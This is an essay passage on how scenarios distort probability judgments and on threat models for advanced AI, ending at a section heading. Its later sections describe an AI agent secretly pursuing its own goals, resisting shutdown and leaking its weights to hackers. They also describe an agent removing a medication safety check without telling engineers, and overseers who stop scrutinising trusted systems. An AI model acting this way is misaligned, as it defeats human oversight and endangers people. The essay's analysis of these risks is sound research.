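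Part of the reason is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of cases. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on the psychology of probability, describes an experiment in which people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel would fit a pattern. They gave a higher number for seven-letter words ending in "ing" than for seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, even though the second group includes all of the first. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. On this account, people estimate an event's probability by thinking of some cases and noting how many include the event, and a scenario gives them a case they don't have to think of themselves.

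### The conjunction fallacy

The guess about "ing" words is an example of the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a specific case likelier than a broader one that includes it. Whenever an earthquake causes a flood, there is a flood, so a flood caused by an earthquake can't be likelier than a flood from any cause. Adding a detail can lower a probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)).

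The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman collected the classic evidence in 1983. Their best-known problem concerns Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. Most people thought she was likelier to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They also ran experiments with short scenarios of the kind planners write. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the coming year. Half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2 percent. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1 percent. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

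Professionals made the same mistake. That July, the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14 percent. The other group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

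Tversky and Kahneman think the invasion raised the estimate because it is a plausible cause of a break. People naturally ask how likely a break would be if Soviet troops entered Poland, and their answer to that easier question raises their estimate that both events will happen. Adding a motive has a similar effect. In a problem about a secretive businessman under police investigation, 23 percent of students thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police," 50 percent did. Scenario writers constantly add causes and motives because a story is hard to follow without them.

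Psychologists still disagree about how much of this is a real error. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* sorts the explanations into three groups. In one, people misread the question; they might, for instance, take "a break in relations" to mean a break without an invasion. According to the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, this explanation doesn't fit the Istanbul forecasters, because each of them saw only one version of the question.

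Another objection, which matters more for anyone worried about failures of imagination, is that the longer question could give forecasters an idea they had missed. Those who had not thought of Poland had some reason to raise their estimate of a break once they read about it. In that case, the first group made the error by overlooking a route to the event. The Istanbul experiment can't show which group made the error. But this objection doesn't apply when the same person answers both questions. In a problem about a health survey, 65 percent of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. A persuasive scenario may be a good reason to raise the estimate for the general event, but the scenario can't be more likely than that event.

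### The unpacking effect

Splitting an event into parts distorts judgment in a related way. When people judge the parts separately, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this "unpacking effect" in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and a fuller description brings to mind more reasons to expect the event. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" more likely than death from "natural causes", though both descriptions mean the same thing.

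The psychologist David Mandel tested this in two experiments with undergraduates in 2005. Some forecasts were for terrorism in general, while others split it into acts by al Qaeda and acts by people unaffiliated with it. Mandel and colleagues later reported that the probabilities for the two parts added up, on average, to 2.4 times the probability for terrorism in general. At that ratio, someone who put the chance of an attack at 10 percent would give the two kinds of attack a total of 24 percent. The British analysts who judged the four tribes made the same sort of mistake.

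More parts produce a larger excess, and the model in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a reason. Suppose a person imagines *N* cases and counts those in which the event happens. Because *N* is small, the person hedges toward 50 percent, as if there had been α extra cases in which the event happened and α in which it didn't. An event with a true probability *p* then gets an average estimate of

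(*Np* + α) / (*N* + 2α).

With the invented values *N* = 10 and α = 1, an event with a 5 percent chance gets an estimate of 12.5 percent. The estimates for four such events, no two of which can happen together, total 50 percent. The true chance that one of the four happens is 20 percent, and a single estimate of that general event is 25 percent. The separate estimates total more because the upward push is applied four times instead of once.

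The pushes cancel out when someone judges only whether something will happen. In the same example, 5 and 95 percent become 12.5 and 87.5, which still add up to 100. In experiments too, the probabilities people give to two possibilities that cover everything add up to about 100 percent on average. Mandel's students divided terrorism into two parts, but that left a third possibility, that there would be no attack. Most scenario exercises involve three or more futures, so the pushes don't cancel out in them.

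### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, the group described in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the "foxes" among them, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, predicted better than the "hedgehogs," who fit events into one big theory.

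Toward the end of the book, Tetlock tested a claim that scenario consultants make to businesses, that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. He had his experts work through many scenarios about whether Canada would break apart and how Japan's economy would do. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterward, they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's total for Canada reached 158 percent.

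Tetlock describes how this happens. An expert starts with the general idea that Canada might disintegrate, then imagines the particulars. Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each episode is vivid and makes sense given the one before it. By the time the expert reaches Alberta, it takes effort to remember all the futures in which Quebec never leaves.

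The experts also became less accurate, since they raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. This result depends partly on the choice of countries. Canada stayed together, and an exercise that makes people take change seriously will look bad whenever little changes. The same exercise on Yugoslavia in 1990 might have looked very good. But the total of 158 percent is wrong whatever happened to Canada.

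In the scenario exercise, the experts who lost the most accuracy were foxes who specialized in the country being discussed. Hedgehogs scoffed at the strange hypotheticals, which protected them. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that after a surprising result foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, and hedgehogs by only 19 percent. Revising quickly is useful when there is new evidence, but in the exercise the foxes seem to have revised just as willingly in response to stories they had made up themselves, and the specialists knew enough to make up convincing ones.

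### When scenarios improve judgment

Other studies have found benefits from using scenarios. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for quantities they were unsure about, which helps people whose ranges are too narrow. He suggested that scenarios counter one bias with another. Support theory can explain this result, because spelling out the alternatives to a favored outcome makes that outcome seem less likely. The premortem probably works the same way, since it has people list the ways a plan could fail.

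The effect of imagining other outcomes depends on how accurate people's confidence is to begin with. It will usually improve the judgment of a planner who is 95 percent sure of success and ought to be 70 percent sure, but it may harm the judgment of one who is already 70 percent sure. Tetlock's foxes were already good forecasters, so they had more accuracy to lose.

Training can also affect these judgments. In the 2010s Tetlock helped lead a team in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that some forecasters were trained in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning, for less than an hour a year in either case. The scenario group learned to explore assumptions, identify drivers and consider best and worst cases. They also learned that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent,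 the rule that the Canada exercise had led people to break. Collins counts the training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company lets an AI agent handle its customer records, and a manager estimates a 20 percent chance that the agent will cause a major data leak within a year. She then separately estimates the chance of a leak by each of four routes. She defines each route by the first thing to go wrong in the year's first leak, so no two can both apply.

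| First thing to go wrong | Judged separately | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides an instruction in a document the agent reads | 10% | 5% |
| The agent misunderstands an ambiguous request | 12% | 6% |
| An employee misuses the agent | 8% | 4% |
| The agent works around a restriction to finish a task | 10% | 5% |
| Total | 40% | 20% |

The separate estimates add up to 40 percent, twice her estimate for the whole. They should add up to no more than 20 percent, and to less if there is a fifth route. To rescale them, she multiplies each by 20/40, which keeps their proportions and makes the total 20 percent.

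If she had instead allowed the routes to overlap, so that one year could include leaks of several kinds, the total could properly exceed the chance of at least one leak, but not by enough to explain the gap. If leaks by the four routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.90), or about 34 percent.

Rescaling makes her numbers consistent, but it also assumes that the 20 percent is right. If that figure came from the record of similar companies, it is probably more reliable than the four guesses. If it was a hunch, and she thought of hidden instructions only when she listed the routes, she should raise the 20 percent before rescaling.

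A chain of steps calls for multiplication. Take a separate scenario about fraud, again with invented figures:

1. The company lets the agent make payments.
2. A fraudster finds out.
3. The fraudster sends a false invoice.
4. The agent pays it.
5. Nobody notices until the money is gone.

The manager judges each of the five steps 80 percent likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent, so the story as a whole probably won't happen even though each step is likely. Raising the estimate for each step to 90 percent brings the result up to 59 percent, and lowering it to 70 percent brings the result down to 17 percent.

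She can multiply the figures only because each one is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If she had judged each step on its own, the chance of the whole sequence would also depend on how the steps are related. It could be as high as 80 percent if one underlying weakness caused all five, because they would tend to happen together. It could be close to zero if the steps tended to exclude one another.

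Tversky and Kahneman also point out that people who judge probabilities with scenarios tend to rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. The manager may therefore overrate her story about the false invoice and underrate the possibility that the payments go wrong in any of many unlikely ways.

### Possibilistic thinking and its critics

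The sociologist Lee Clarke recommends possibilistic thinking for extreme events, which means ranking scenarios by their impact and leaving probability aside. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe a similar belief among scenario planners that there are too many possible futures to discuss anything but how plausible each one is.

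The case for detailed scenarios is strongest for events without precedent. Planners at the start of the nuclear age had no war between nuclear powers to study. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios to give them what he called "ersatz experience," a phrase that Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) applies to any situation with no clear past analog. Probability estimates for such events can be nearly worthless. Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by a factor of up to a billion.

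Even a careful estimate can mislead when an adversary can respond to it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers research their options before choosing and act on their own probabilities, which may differ from those of even a perfectly calibrated defender. People also tend to round small probabilities down to zero. The FAA's analysts called a suicide hijacking unlikely, and nobody planned for one. A planner who skips the estimate and asks what would happen next may at least discover which defenses are missing.

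In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) accept much of this argument. They cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal officials would clash. These lessons were useful however likely a smallpox attack was. But they worry about "futurethink," their word for using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies.

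Montgomery and Nelson's main objection is that readers supply a probability when the writer leaves it out. Readers may anchor on one of several scenarios, or judge a story likely because it fits what they already believe. Frightening stories make this worse because fear leads people to treat possible events as probable. Montgomery and Nelson expect planners to find AI doomsday scenarios especially hard to handle.

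As evidence from the Cold War, they cite research by Nancy Kanwisher, according to which 90 percent of the RAND Corporation's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a highly unlikely event. Planning for such an attack led the government to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. Preparing for a scenario can therefore do harm. They also mention that President Clinton increased spending on biodefense after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise, though that doesn't show the money was wasted.

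On AI, they single out the thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips exterminates humanity in a fight over resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and complain that it draws attention away from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. The conjunction rule supports part of this, since "an AI seizes power to make paperclips" can't be likelier than "an AI seizes power." But it also suggests that the two dangers overlap, because the paperclip story is largely about an AI seizing power.

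They propose that scenarios make a "minimal rewrite of the future," with no heroic assumptions about technology, and that writers respect what organizations can actually do. The second rule is sensible, because armies do not adopt new technology perfectly or all at once. The first is riskier in a field that moves quickly. In 2020, it could easily have ruled out a scenario in which, within six years, AI models worked on software unattended for hours. The National Intelligence Council's forecasters already tended to underestimate the speed of change, and a rule like this would have pushed them to underestimate it further.

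Possibilists can answer that much preparation doesn't require a probability, because a measure such as a stronger cockpit door helps in many scenarios. But when a budget can't cover every measure, somebody has to choose among scenarios, and ranking them by harm alone favors whoever imagines the worst one. Richard Danzig, whom Montgomery and Nelson quote, wrote that no number of scenarios removes the need for "strategies for coping with uncertainty."

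Possibilists can also point to how badly people have estimated the arrival of advanced AI. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. He later called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. A forecaster could reply that Yudkowsky could criticize his old view so precisely only because he had written it down as a number. Both sides have a point, because a narrow estimate with nothing behind it is misleading, but a wide range with reasons attached still tells a reader more than no estimate at all.

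### Separating imagination from estimation

The two camps could divide the work, with one group writing scenarios without worrying about the odds and another estimating probabilities afterward. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an essay by Scoblic and Tetlock in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns the idea into a procedure. Agachi and Pasternak Jørgensen work at RAND, and Hickman works at Metaculus, a company that runs a public forecasting site.

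The procedure starts with an ordinary scenario exercise. The team then breaks each scenario into its drivers and the signals that it is starting to happen. They turn the signals into questions that events will clearly settle, and keep the ones policymakers would learn the most from. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. As the forecasts change, the team feeds them back into the scenarios, and a surprising answer is a reason to reconsider a scenario's assumptions.

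The best evidence for separate estimates comes from Tversky and Kahneman's health survey. When they added a question about what percentage of the men were over 55, before the one about older men with heart attacks, the share of students who made the conjunction error fell from 65 to 31 percent. When they asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, the share fell to 25 percent, and with both changes it fell to 11 percent. A forecaster could similarly ask how many of 100 similar companies would have a leak of any kind, and only then how many would have one from a hidden instruction. Averaging several people's estimates should also help, as it did with the British analysts.

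The evidence for having different people write scenarios and estimate their odds is only indirect. Tetlock's specialists lost accuracy after inventing futures themselves, and anyone who has spent a week on a story has some reason to defend it. But no published trial seems to have compared people who estimated the odds of their own scenarios with people who estimated the odds of scenarios they had not written. RAND's forecasting program, which worked with Metaculus and drew forecasts from several thousand people, would have been a good place to run one. RAND has since closed the program and keeps its site as an archive.

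Forecasters who never see the story, however, may miss the route that makes the event plausible, as some of the Istanbul group perhaps missed the route through Poland. They could first estimate the probability of the general event, then read the scenario as a bare list of steps and revise their estimate. If they write down both numbers, anyone can see how far the scenario moved them and ask whether it gave them a good enough reason to revise.

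## Written scenarios and threat models for advanced AI

A threat model describes a path from a cause, through specific steps and conditions, to a specific harm. It is close to the bare list of steps a forecaster might read instead of a story. AI companies and safety researchers write threat models for failures that have not happened, such as an AI system that nobody can shut down, so they cannot check the whole path against past cases. Readers therefore need to know which steps have happened, which are guesses, and what evidence would show that the path is wrong.

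### How to build a threat model

The writer of a scenario can work backward from a harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it, as engineers do in fault tree analysis. The writer can also work forward from an event, such as the failure of a part, to its possible consequences, as in event tree analysis. With AI, the starting point is often a new capability, such as the ability to find unknown security flaws in software.

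The writer next fills in the steps and records what must be true for each one to happen. When the 9/11 commissioners did this for a suicide hijacking, they reasoned from the need for a pilot to flight schools. The writer then marks each step as observed, inferred from something observed, or assumed, and names a finding that would rule out the path. The labels and the finding are easy to leave out because a story reads just as well without them.

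Numbers can come next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a field in which scenario writing and risk estimation are still poorly connected. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to join the two in a six-step method, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
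2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the experts' ranges by computer simulation.

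Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups each attempt a certain attack four times a year. The attack requires three tactics, which work 50, 40 and 25 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked. Five percent of the 200 attempts, or ten, succeed. At $2 million each, they cost $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate of the third tactic, the cost rises to $40 million. If it also lets each group try twice as often, the cost rises to $80 million. The calculation shows which effects of the model are worth measuring, and subtracting the original $20 million avoids blaming AI for damage that would have happened anyway.

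Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI for checking such estimates. They still prefer numbers, because a prediction that damage will grow tenfold is easier to prove wrong than one that it will grow "significantly."

### Marking the steps of a loss-of-control model

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) set out a longer path. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and they argue that society will very probably face a threat of losing control of AI at some point. In their account, AI keeps improving, and organizations give it more important work and wider access to get the benefits. Society then enters a "state of vulnerability," in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they would need to cause a loss of control. After that, it takes only a catalyst, which could be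 misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or an ordinary malfunction.

They do not label the steps by strength of evidence. As of late 2026, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much more capable | Observed so far; further progress is inferred | Several years without clear improvement |
| Organizations use it for high-stakes work and give it wide access | Observed in software and some government work; inferred elsewhere | Armies and power companies keep its access narrow despite the pressure to compete |
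| AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control | Assumed | Very capable systems repeatedly fail to get past safeguards in realistic tests |
| Misalignment or a malfunction sets off the harm | Observed on a small scale, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform; inferred on a large one | A long record of capable systems in wide use without serious misbehavior |
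| People can't stop the harm, or can do so only at great cost | Assumed | Operators quickly contain several serious failures |

The early steps have the best evidence, but the conclusion depends at least as much on the two steps that are assumed. A reader impressed by recent AI progress could easily accept the whole path, even though that progress is mostly relevant to the first step.

The word "eventually" also makes the argument hard to refute. If the chance of losing control were a constant 1 percent a year, it would be 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century. At 0.01 percent a year, it would be only about 1 percent over a century. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so readers can't tell from their argument which case is more likely. But much of their advice doesn't depend on the odds. They recommend, for example, giving an AI system only the permissions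 its task requires, which would also limit the damage from hackers and careless employees.

### Dated stories, catalogues and short accidents

Other writers describe the path as a story with dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published on April 3, 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. During 2027 the agents advance from automating programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One of them, Agent-4, secretly works toward its own goals. The story has two endings. In the "slowdown," OpenBrain discovers the problem and shuts Agent-4 down, and in the "race," AI kills everyone.

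The writers drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Unlike the National Intelligence Council, which said its futures were not predictions, they aimed for accuracy.

In January 2026 the group published a variant by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, then joins forces with the leading Chinese AI. Veld kept the original dates so readers could see the effect of the two changes. This is a good way to use scenarios. But Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive,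 so readers can't tell how much of the new plot comes from those smaller changes.

A catalogue of risks covers more dangers than a scenario does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts dangers into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and also discusses conditions that make them worse, such as competition and indifference. A catalogue helps planners notice when a plan omits a whole category of risk. It usually gives less detail about the order of events, which planners need to choose indicators.

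A 2021 policy brief by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a third form, describing hypothetical but realistic AI accidents. A short accident scenario needs few assumptions, so readers can judge it against similar failures of older technology. Veld's story contains one, in which a hospital network asks an AI agent to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the agent removes a safety check that is rarely triggered, and four patients die. The agent knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers, but a careless contractor could have made the same change.

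### Threat models in developers' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain precautions as their models improve. Most of these frameworks tie the precautions to capabilities. For instance, a company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it can. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk. The harm also depends on who wants to use the model, what else they need and whether anyone stops them, and a threat model spells out those steps.

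Meta's framework makes threat models more central. It describes exercises in which staff and outside experts work out how different people might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and workshops to look for new scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this approach only 25 percent for outside validation, because experts who help write a threat model have not independently reviewed the finished version. A company could have outsiders both help write the threat model and review it, and the review would cost little compared with training a model.

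The wording of these exercises has another weakness. Scenarios about how someone might "use" a model leave little room for catastrophes that nobody intended.

Some developers go further and analyze a particular model. In 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that describes several pathways to harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a certain purpose. A safety case can only rule out pathways its writers have thought of, so it needs a good set of threat models.

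### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* gives many dates and figures, so people can check it in a way they couldn't check most of the Global Trends futures. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario. An August update added verdicts on the first half of 2026.

| What the authors wrote | What happened |
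|---|---|
| AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 percent |
| The leading company reaches $18 billion in annualized revenue by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and companies find uses for them anyway | Broadly accurate |
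| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about two months of one another |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

This is a good record for such specific claims, but the overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, averaging all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and the median of the 15 is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who did the grading, chose the lower figure because they didn't want computing power to dominate, but in July they added a note raising the estimate to about 75 percent.

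In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of the clearest misses. Dropping them makes sense for measuring current speed, but it means this grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The group said its biggest error was its forecast of how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey, then wondered whether the survey was a poor measure. It may have been, but forecasters nearly always find reasons to doubt the measure after a miss.

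Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyzes a survey of forecasts for that year and gives some idea of how hard these predictions were. The survey forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on the same programming test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* overestimated the test score too, but its revenue forecast was more accurate.

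All these grades concern the story's background. Its most important claims are that an AI system will secretly turn against its developers in late 2027 and that they may fail to stop it. The background of the National Intelligence Council's letter about a naval war mostly came true, but the war didn't happen. A good score for 2025 is a reason to take the story's forecasts of the speed of AI progress seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals a superhuman AI would have.

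### The argument over the timelines

Many readers took AI 2027 as a firm prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Its authors considered that the most likely single year, but they thought the chance of AGI having arrived wouldn't reach 50 percent until somewhat later. They added a note explaining this to the website in November 2025. The note should have been there from the start, because the scenario had reached almost a million visitors within weeks.

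Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| January 2026 | AI codes autonomously in the early 2030s; superintelligence arrives in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 |

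The January forecast comes from the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the April one from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The main outside criticism concerns the model behind the original dates. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The authors had extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. In one version of the model, each doubling of this horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling, from 15 minutes to 30, takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. Even an infinite number of doublings then takes a limited time:

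4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, whatever the starting point. Titotal pointed out that even AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would become a superhuman programmer before the end of 2029. The authors gave this curve a probability of roughly 40 percent, but fixed the crucial 10 percent figure without testing other values. Titotal found little evidence for it, and objected that the impressive graphs made the story look better supported than it was.

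The AI 2027 forecasters conceded several mistakes, dropped one of their arguments and paid their critic, titotal, $500. They defended the basic idea, arguing that someone who can do a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. They also argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when there is no good data on them, and that nobody had published a better model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places.

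Titotal was right about the curve, because a model whose answer hardly depends on how good AI is today is little help in predicting when it will become superhuman. But the forecast date could still be right despite the weak argument for it, and in November 2026 the evidence shifted in its favor. The evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the effect of AI on research five months ahead of the scenario.

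It was also unlikely under their newer model. Less than three months earlier, even the version with the most aggressive assumptions had put the chance of such a large effect below 4 percent. So the story has held up better than the models, which supports titotal's complaint that the models were a poor basis for the dates.

Forecasters still disagree about the next few years, though the gap has narrowed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report, as well as many skeptics. In a November debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would surpass human experts through an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 at more than 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Both thought the chance was high enough to require a serious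 plan.

### Whether experts agree on the threats

Experts disagree about which threats matter most, as well as about dates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. The experts picked their top three concerns from 24 risks, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 27 percent.

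Experts rating the risks in their own fields gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would imply an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against that inference because the risks overlap and the experts were not asked for a total. The unpacking effect may also have inflated the separate figures. The study would have been more informative if some of the experts had estimated the chance of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind.

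Saeri and colleagues also point out that experts rating the same risk may have pictured different paths to the harm. Two experts might both give a high figure for "dangerous capabilities", one because of terrorists and the other because of a rogue AI, and their agreement would mean little. Differing definitions cause a similar problem. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by many governments, defines a loss of control as having no clear way to regain it, whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI developers doesn't require that.

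A written scenario should help by giving everyone the same sequence of events to judge, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts to rank five written scenarios by risk, and nearly every scenario received every rank from first to last. Eight people are too few to show what experts in general think. But the reasons they gave showed that some had focused on the obstacles while others assumed the AI would overcome them. This disagreement is about particular steps, so researchers can try to settle it with tests.

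*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The paper interprets their lower concern as a sign that they lack knowledge. It could equally mean that people who are already worried choose to study the subject.

### Slow failures, interactions and negligence

Threat models work best for a harm with a clear beginning. Murray and colleagues do not claim their method suits diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labor market disruption. Stix and colleagues left gradual human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain to fit their method. Both choices are reasonable, but together they mean that slow failures get less careful analysis than sudden ones, regardless of their importance.

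Researchers have thought of slow failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists several, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on machines. But researchers mostly haven't taken the next step of working out how each failure could develop, under what conditions, and which indicators would reveal it. Before 2001, the idea of a suicide hijacking had also been raised but not developed in this way. To track dependence on AI, for example, a hospital could test each year how well its doctors diagnose patients with the software turned off, and decide in advance how large a decline would require action.

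Interactions between AI systems have also received little attention. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) presents itself as the first study to focus on AI agents, their interactions and society-wide harm together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers worry that agents might collude or fail at the same time, but evidence is still limited. Veld's variant does include two scheming AIs that work together. A more mundane possibility, which any single company's threat model would probably omit, is that thousands of companies use agents built on the same model, and those agents all misread the same unusual invoice on the same morning.

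Negligence may be the most common cause of AI failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates organizational failure from misalignment and deliberate misuse, partly because each may need different safeguards. Better alignment training would not help a company whose staff ignore alarms. Writers probably neglect such failures because a story about an unread message is dull, and because companies find it easier to imagine an enemy than their own carelessness.

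One remedy is to make the search for scenarios more mechanical. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts from a diagram of who controls what in an AI system and lists the unsafe actions each controller could take. The researchers then had an AI model generate ways each action might come about, checked the resulting scenarios, of which there were about 250, and had the AI group them into about 30 types. In one type, the overseers trust a system because it has worked well so far, and stop examining what it produces. In another, they see exactly what the system is doing, but their list of threats doesn't include that kind of harm.

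The second type is a failure of imagination in the Commission's sense, and the researchers identified it by following a routine procedure. The procedure does less well on the other test because the descriptions of the scenario types don't include likelihoods. A safety team with time to investigate only five of the 30 would still have to decide which ones to choose.

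## Tabletop exercises on AI crises

Even good threat models don't show what people would do if one of the failures happened. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles, usually as senior officials, and respond to a scripted crisis in turns. Richard Clarke's 1998 Learjet exercise worked this way. Researchers have since run hundreds of exercises on advanced AI, with players ranging from students to former deputy secretaries of government departments.

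### RAND's two-hour format

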